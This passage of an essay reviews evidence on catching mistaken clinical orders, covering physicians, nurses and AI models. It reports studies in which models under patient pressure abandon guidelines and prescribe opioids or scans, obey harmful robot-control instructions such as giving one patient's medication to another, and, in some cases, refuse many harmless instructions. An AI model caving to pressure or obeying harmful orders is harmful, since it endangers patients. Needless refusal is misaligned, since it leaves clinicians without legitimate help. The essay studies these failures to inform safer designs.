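| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate the effect of a flawed suggestion, because half of the cases in the second group had none. If the harm was confined to the other half, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in the leading diagnosis means an average loss of about 29 points in the flawed cases. The loss was probably larger among participants who read a flawed suggestion, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians would still have been right in roughly six out of ten flawed cases, so they often rejected the errors or never read them.

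The trial shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice. It can't show that the physicians would have done better with no advice, because every participant had access to ChatGPT. A physician who could not have solved a case alone and received a wrong suggestion missed the help that the other group got, but may not have abandoned a correct judgement. The trial also had no comparison group of physicians without the training, so the course may have helped even though it did not prevent the errors.

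Doctors can also fail as checkers by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One possible reason it gives is that people, especially experts, tend to distrust and override a computer's advice even when they know it is more accurate. Another is that doctors who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to check it. A hospital that only warned its doctors about automation bias could therefore make them less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

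The order of work can make a doctor's check more independent. For a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system in which the clinician and the model each assessed the case before the model produced a synthesis. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read the suggestion before forming a view.

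### What a reader of the summary can catch

A doctor who reviews an AI summary of a record often has much less information than the physicians in that trial, who had the whole case. In a case described by one of Bell and colleagues' respondents, the physician had read only the summary of a pathology report, which listed two lymph nodes with cancer. The patient had also read the detailed report, which listed three, and the difference changed the stage of the disease and the options for treatment.

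A reviewer who sees only the summary can catch statements that contradict each other or that no doctor would believe, such as a hysterectomy in a man. "Two positive nodes" is plausible and contradicts nothing else in the summary. An allergy that the model left out is even harder to notice, because the summary reads just as well without it. To catch these mistakes, the reviewer has to open the record. But if the record is wrong, opening it may only make the reviewer more confident in the mistake. In the "PE" case, only the patient or the original entry could have corrected the physician.

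The review is also a primed check, because the reviewer reads the model's conclusions first. For an independent check, someone would have to read the record without the summary, and then the summary would save no time. Hospitals can't do that for every patient, but they have two options that take less time.

One approach is to check only the facts that the decision depends on. If a summary recommends a scan because of an earlier clot, the reviewer traces the clot to the first entry that mentions it and asks the patient about it. The reviewer doesn't check an appendectomy listed in the same summary, because the recommendation doesn't depend on it. This takes a minute or two and brings in sources that the model did not have or did not use.

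The hospital could also make fully independent checks of a random sample of summaries. A clinician writes down the main facts from the record without seeing the summary, and a colleague compares those facts with the summary. If 2% of summaries contain a serious mistake, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The hospital could then estimate how many mistakes its ordinary reviewers let through, which it can't learn from the reviewers' own approvals. For some of the sample, the clinician should also go through the facts with the patient, because otherwise the check would count errors copied from the record as correct.

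## What gets a subordinate, human or AI, to challenge a mistaken order?

A checker who notices a mistaken order still has to object to it, and the person who gave the order has to listen. Nurses and junior doctors often keep quiet because they doubt themselves or fear the reaction, and AI models often give way when a clinician argues or insists. Some hospitals train subordinates to speak up, some try to change how senior people behave, and some give subordinates the authority to stop a procedure. The randomized evidence is better for changing how senior people behave than for training subordinates. Programmes that gave subordinates the authority to stop a procedure had striking results, but they changed several other things at the same time.

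### Training the subordinate

Courses in speaking up usually teach set phrases and a rule for what to do if the phrases don't work. One common set, CUS, escalates from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". Under the two-challenge rule, a nurse who gets no proper answer to her first objection repeats it, and if that fails, she goes to someone more senior. The phrases mean she doesn't have to compose a challenge under pressure, and the rule lets her present it as routine instead of personal.

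Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*, tested training in speaking up on 70 nurses who cared for women during or after childbirth. They randomly assigned each nurse to practise either speaking-up techniques or a method for handing over patients. Later, each nurse learned of a patient's abnormal vital signs in what she believed was a real encounter. Raters who did not know which training she had received used a five-point scale to score how firmly she spoke up.

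| Average score | Trained to speak up | Trained in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and delivery nurses | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Postpartum nurses | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| All nurses | 2.00 | 1.65 |

The overall difference could be due to chance, but the difference among postpartum nurses probably was not. The training seems to have brought them almost to the level of the labour nurses, who may have had more practice with emergencies. But the subgroup had 38 nurses, and Oner and colleagues doubt that a gain of less than one point matters much to patients. The trial deserves more weight than most research on speaking up because the nurses did not know anyone was testing them.

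Experienced doctors did not benefit either. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* reports a randomized experiment in which 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston attended a 50-minute workshop, half before a simulated operation and half afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to speak up. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three situations.

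The anaesthesiologists' explanations suggest why. The obstacles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions. A doctor can use a set phrase to object, but it won't help her judge whether she is right, and it won't make the surgeon less angry.

Training may work better for some people than for others. *Speaking up for patient safety* (Weiss, 2014) found that a course for mixed anaesthesia teams made nurses speak up more but had no effect on residents. A review of such courses for nurses, summarised by PSNet, concluded that structured content, several teaching methods and enough time were critical, so a 50-minute course may have been too short.

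### Changing the senior person

A few words from a surgeon had a much larger effect on whether trainees spoke up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned on a simulator that they must burn tissue before cutting it. They then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The students were randomly assigned to two groups. The surgeon encouraged one group with phrases such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other with phrases such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning.

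Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). With so few students, the true difference could be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even the low end is large. All the students had just learned the correct sequence, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

No group worked with a surgeon who said nothing either way, so the experiment can't show whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt. Some of the discouraged students may also have kept quiet because the surgeon had told them to, rather than because they feared his reaction. The researchers changed the surgeon's behaviour by giving him a script. A hospital would have to get its own surgeons to encourage students every day and to mean it when a student interrupts, which the experiment did not attempt.

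Subtler aspects of how a team is led may matter too. In simulations described by Weiss, residents were more willing to speak up when the leader said "we", but this was true of nurses only if they already felt close to the physicians. When Krenz and colleagues filmed simulated emergencies, nurses took longer to voice a first suggestion or doubt in teams where leadership was concentrated among fewer people.

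### Giving nurses the authority to stop

At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, a surgical intensive care unit changed the rules instead. The unit wanted to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins). Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit*, describe five measures that the hospital introduced over almost three years:

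- From February 1999, staff received education about infection control.
- From June 1999, a cart held all the supplies, which doctors had previously collected from eight places.
- From June 2001, the team asked every day whether it could remove any lines.
- From November 2001, the bedside nurse filled in a checklist during each insertion.
- From December 2001, the nurse could stop the insertion, except in an emergency, if the doctor broke the guidelines. If the doctor did not correct the problem, the nurse was to page the attending physician.

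Before nurses had the authority to intervene, they secretly observed 26 procedures over two weeks and found that doctors followed all the guidelines in 62% of them. In the first month with that authority, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 procedures (32%). If doctors were still breaking the guidelines about as often as before, in 38% of procedures, the nurses must have challenged most of the violations. But the doctors now knew that nurses were watching, so there may have been fewer violations to challenge.

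The nurses said they felt more comfortable intervening because everyone now expected it. The rule made speaking up less risky for a nurse. It also made her more likely to be right, since she was comparing what she saw with a short written list, and made it more likely that someone would act, since a named senior doctor backed her.

Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to none in late 2002. The nurses had the authority to stop a procedure for only the last of those five years, so that authority can't have caused all of the fall. The rate also fell in a comparison unit that received only the education, from 5.7 to 1.6.

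The approach then spread to intensive care units across Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) covered 103 units, nearly all in that state. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

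The paper offers little direct evidence that nurses stopped doctors, although the story is often told that way. It mentions that "providers were stopped" when they skipped a step, but not who stopped them or how often. The researchers did not compare the parts of the programme, and they could not randomize the units because all the teams wanted to start. The project also asked hospitals to stock chlorhexidine, a skin disinfectant that only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been including in their kits. Better disinfectant would prevent infections whether or not nurses challenged doctors.

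### Does a checklist work, or the way a team uses it?

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist that prompts the operating team to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the procedure. Eight hospitals in eight countries recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32), and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

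A 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller change across Ontario after the province made checklists compulsory. Deaths fell by 8.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Atul Gawande and Alex Haynes, who led the eight-hospital study.

Urbach and Dimick find it implausible that a surgical checklist could halve deaths when most hospitals already required most of its steps. Deaths after surgery had been falling anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would make almost any new measure look more effective than it was. They also object to studies that compare operations where the checklist was completed with operations where it wasn't. In a Dutch hospital, the checklist made no significant difference to deaths overall, but patients whose teams had completed it had less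 than half the odds of dying.

A list that has no effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of patients die after planned operations and 6% after emergencies, whether or not the team completes the list. Teams complete it in 720 of 800 planned operations but only 60 of 200 emergencies. About 11 of the 780 patients with a completed list die (1.4%), compared with about 9 of the 220 others (4.2%), a death rate three times as high.

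Haynes and Gawande reply that the Ontario study measured the effect only three months after hospitals started using the checklist, and included many minor operations that few patients die from. They point to Scotland, where a well-supported programme coincided with a 39% fall in deaths after surgery, with no such change among patients who had no operation. In England, where hospitals had to use the checklist but got little help with it, staff ticked the boxes but used it inconsistently.

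Both sides accept that these studies can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training and effort that came with it, and both think the checklist can improve how teams work together. They disagree mainly about how many lives that saves. A halving of deaths seems implausibly large, but Ontario's result is compatible with a modest benefit. That result also shows how little a hospital can learn from completed forms, which are weak evidence that a conversation took place, just as signatures are weak evidence of an independent double check.

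### Telling a model to hold firm

For an AI model, the obvious equivalent of training is an instruction to follow the guidelines. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such an instruction under pressure. They had 19 models play an emergency doctor. Each model's instructions included the relevant guideline and a request to be helpful and empathetic. Another model played a patient who wanted something the guideline advised against: opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a migraine. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, even when the doctor refused.

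The models agreed to the request in just over a third of the 1,425 conversations, but individual models ranged from two that never agreed in 75 conversations to one that agreed in all 75.

| Share of conversations in which the model gave way | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
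| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 19 models | 27.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% |

The patient's method made little difference, as fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertions and invented studies each succeeded in 35% to 39% of conversations. The type of request mattered more, perhaps because the models' training data covered the dangers of opioids more thoroughly than the drawbacks of unnecessary scans. A hospital should test several kinds of order, because anyone who tested GPT-5 only on opioids and antibiotics would have concluded that it never gave in.

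Peng and colleagues conclude that instructions alone can't make a model safe. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. Every model received the guideline, so we can't tell how much it helped, but seven models gave way less than 10% of the time. Some models evidently follow the instruction more reliably than others, much as assertiveness training seems to help some nurses more than others.

The pressure in this test came from patients. The models in the exam-question experiments had mostly ignored patients' factual claims. A model can reject a wrong fact, but a frightened patient's plea for a scan appeals to its instruction to be helpful. Pressure from a senior doctor could have a different effect. The test took place in October 2025 and included some models that were already old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

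*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a mistaken order. In it, 72 models controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give patient A the medication labelled for patient B or to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, as judged by another model. The median rate was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open ones.

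The researchers then reminded the 17 models with the highest rates to be responsible, but the average fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 7.0% of harmless instructions before the reminders and 96.3% afterwards, which would make it useless on a ward. Strong models can also refuse without good judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9% across all the models.

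Most of these instructions were wrong for any patient. A doctor's mistaken order usually looks ordinary and is wrong only for the particular patient, because of an allergy, a kidney problem or a drug already given. An agent has to find that fact in the record before it has a reason to object. The models were also less likely to refuse plausible instructions, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than openly destructive ones, so their overall refusal rates may overstate how often they would refuse an ordinary clinical mistake.

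### Blocking the order in software

Ordinary code could enforce a stop rule for an AI agent by comparing each order with the record and blocking it while a conflict remains, regardless of what the doctor has told the agent or what the agent has concluded. In Hofling's experiment, a program that compared the dose with the maximum on the label would have blocked the order every time.

The details decide whether this is a real stop. The Hopkins nurses had a short list, an exception for emergencies and a senior doctor to call. A program needs the same:

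- Someone other than the agent must lift the block, and the agent must not be able to edit the entry that triggered it. Otherwise a doctor who persuades the agent has also defeated the rule.
- If the doctor who gave the order can dismiss the block with one click, it is only a warning. For the most dangerous conflicts, a pharmacist or a second doctor should have to agree.
- In an emergency, the doctor needs a way to proceed at once, with someone reviewing the decision afterwards.

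Unlike paper, software can also enforce a checklist by looking for the potassium result in the record, so nobody has to trust a ticked box or the agent's statement that it checked.

But a block is only as reliable as the record it is based on. Fewer than 5% of patients recorded as allergic to penicillin truly are, so at least 95 of every 100 penicillin orders that such a rule blocked would have been safe. The rule would protect the few patients with a real allergy but send the rest to a second-choice antibiotic, unless each block led someone to ask about the original reaction or arrange a test.

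A block also does nothing about orders that nobody places. The patient who never received heparin and the motorcyclist who needed another scan were both harmed by inaction. And a hospital can write rules only for mistakes it can describe in advance, such as a skipped test or an excessive dose. In the simulated record system described earlier, fixed rules caught every skipped test but none of the orders with the wrong code. A person or a model still has to notice the mistakes that rules miss and object to them.

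A programmed version of the two-challenge rule could help with models that object at first and give way later, as many do. In one conversation shown in *SycoEval-EM*, a Gemini model cited the evidence against a CT scan but ordered the scan by the third exchange. The software would save the agent's first objection and, if the doctor dismissed it twice without resolving the conflict, send the saved text to another clinician, even if the agent had since agreed with the doctor. No study covered here has tested this design, so a hospital would have to find out how often the saved objections were worth reading.

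### Software that raises the concern for someone

AI can also pass on a concern that a person has but does not voice. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. They check the patient more often and write comments in the record, but other staff rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The paper describes CONCERN, a system that uses machine learning to find these patterns in nurses' charting and turn them into a warning the whole team can see.

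This works around the authority gradient without reducing it, because the nurse's extra checks trigger a warning and she does not have to challenge anyone. Such a warning might have sent a doctor to the bedside of the paralysed motorcyclist, whose nurses had recorded what the surgeons missed. It would have shown that the nurses were worried but not that his legs no longer moved, so somebody would still have had to read the nurses' notes or ask them.

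*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* sets out a randomized trial at two sites. The researchers assigned groups of patients, not individuals, to care with or without the system, and measured deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, readmissions and unplanned transfers to intensive care. In the results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the risk of death was about a third lower with the system, while the risk of an unplanned transfer was about a quarter higher. The extra transfers may partly explain the lower risk of death, if doctors acted sooner on patients they would otherwise have left on the ward.

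Warnings do not always have that effect. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes an earlier trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. An automatic system flagged patients at risk of dying or needing intensive care, and it raised few alerts about patients who stayed well. But sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time had no effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. The recipient may have mattered, because a nurse manager who gets an alert still has to persuade a doctor, but the two systems also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

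Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, use AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, checks their notes as they type and alerts them to possible problems. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship and then treat almost everything. A green mark means the tool found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning, which opens on the screen, before continuing, but still decides what to do.

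*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. For diagnostic errors, that is one fewer visit with an error in every 18. Among patients reached by telephone afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

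Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, ran the study. Reviewers judged care from clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Better note-taking could most easily explain the largest improvement, a 32% drop in history-taking errors. It doesn't explain the drops in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable drugs as easily, since a longer note doesn't correct a wrong prescription.

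A randomized trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics, published in the summer of 2026, had similar results. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but their patients did not do significantly better in the short term. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. Most primary care patients recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, and there were only about 200 treatment failures in all, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

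The benefit may lie in rare cases that barely affect such averages. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect after she heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. Without it, she said, the child "would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the defect.

### Objections that cost nothing

Several of the hospital remedies work by making people less afraid to speak up, which has no clear counterpart in software. A surgeon's encouragement could still affect a model, though not by reducing fear. When a clinician's list of diagnoses began with an admission of doubt, models added diagnoses that the clinician had left out. If a doctor types "do what I say", an agent may treat that as an ordinary instruction. The hospital can prevent this by putting the invitation to object in the system's standing instructions, where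 an impatient user can't withdraw it.

Fear does make objections more informative. A nurse who expects to be punished for objecting will usually do so only when she is fairly sure or the danger is great, so a surgeon who hears an objection has good reason to stop. A model has no such fear, so its objections carry information only if the hospital has set a sensible threshold for when it should object. If the threshold is too low, users will soon learn to ignore the objections, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

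An agent that objects more often can lead to fewer errors being corrected. Suppose a doctor signs 200 orders a day, two of which are wrong. One version of an agent objects to 40 orders, including both wrong ones. A more selective version objects to four, including one of the wrong ones. If the doctor considered every objection, she would do better with the first version. But if 40 interruptions a day lead her to consider only one objection in four, she would correct an average of half a wrong order a day with the first version. With the second, she would correct one a day, as long as she considers all four objections.

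Penda met this problem while building its tool. In early tests, red warnings appeared whenever part of a patient's history was missing. This was reasonable in theory, but busy clinicians couldn't act on so many warnings, so the team relaxed the threshold while keeping red warnings for missing vital signs. At one stage, acknowledging a warning triggered another check, and clinicians got stuck in a loop of pop-ups. Even in the finished version, 45% of visits initially produced a red warning. That fell to 35% during the study, probably because clinicians learned to do or write down what the tool checked for before it issued a warning.

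Timing affected whether clinicians listened. The team first considered checking the plan when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The finished tool therefore checks each part of the note as soon as the clinician moves on from it. A nurse who stops a catheter insertion before the needle goes in also intervenes before the action is hard to reverse.

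An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none unsafe, but in many cases the clinician had not followed advice that was correct and easy to act on. Korom and colleagues report that the later version had a larger effect once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it.

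A hospital that gives an AI agent the job of objecting to mistaken orders should review a sample of the objections that doctors dismissed. If most of those objections were wrong, the agent needs a stricter threshold for raising them. If most were right, the problem is with the doctors or with how and when the objections reach them, and making the agent more insistent could make doctors listen even less.
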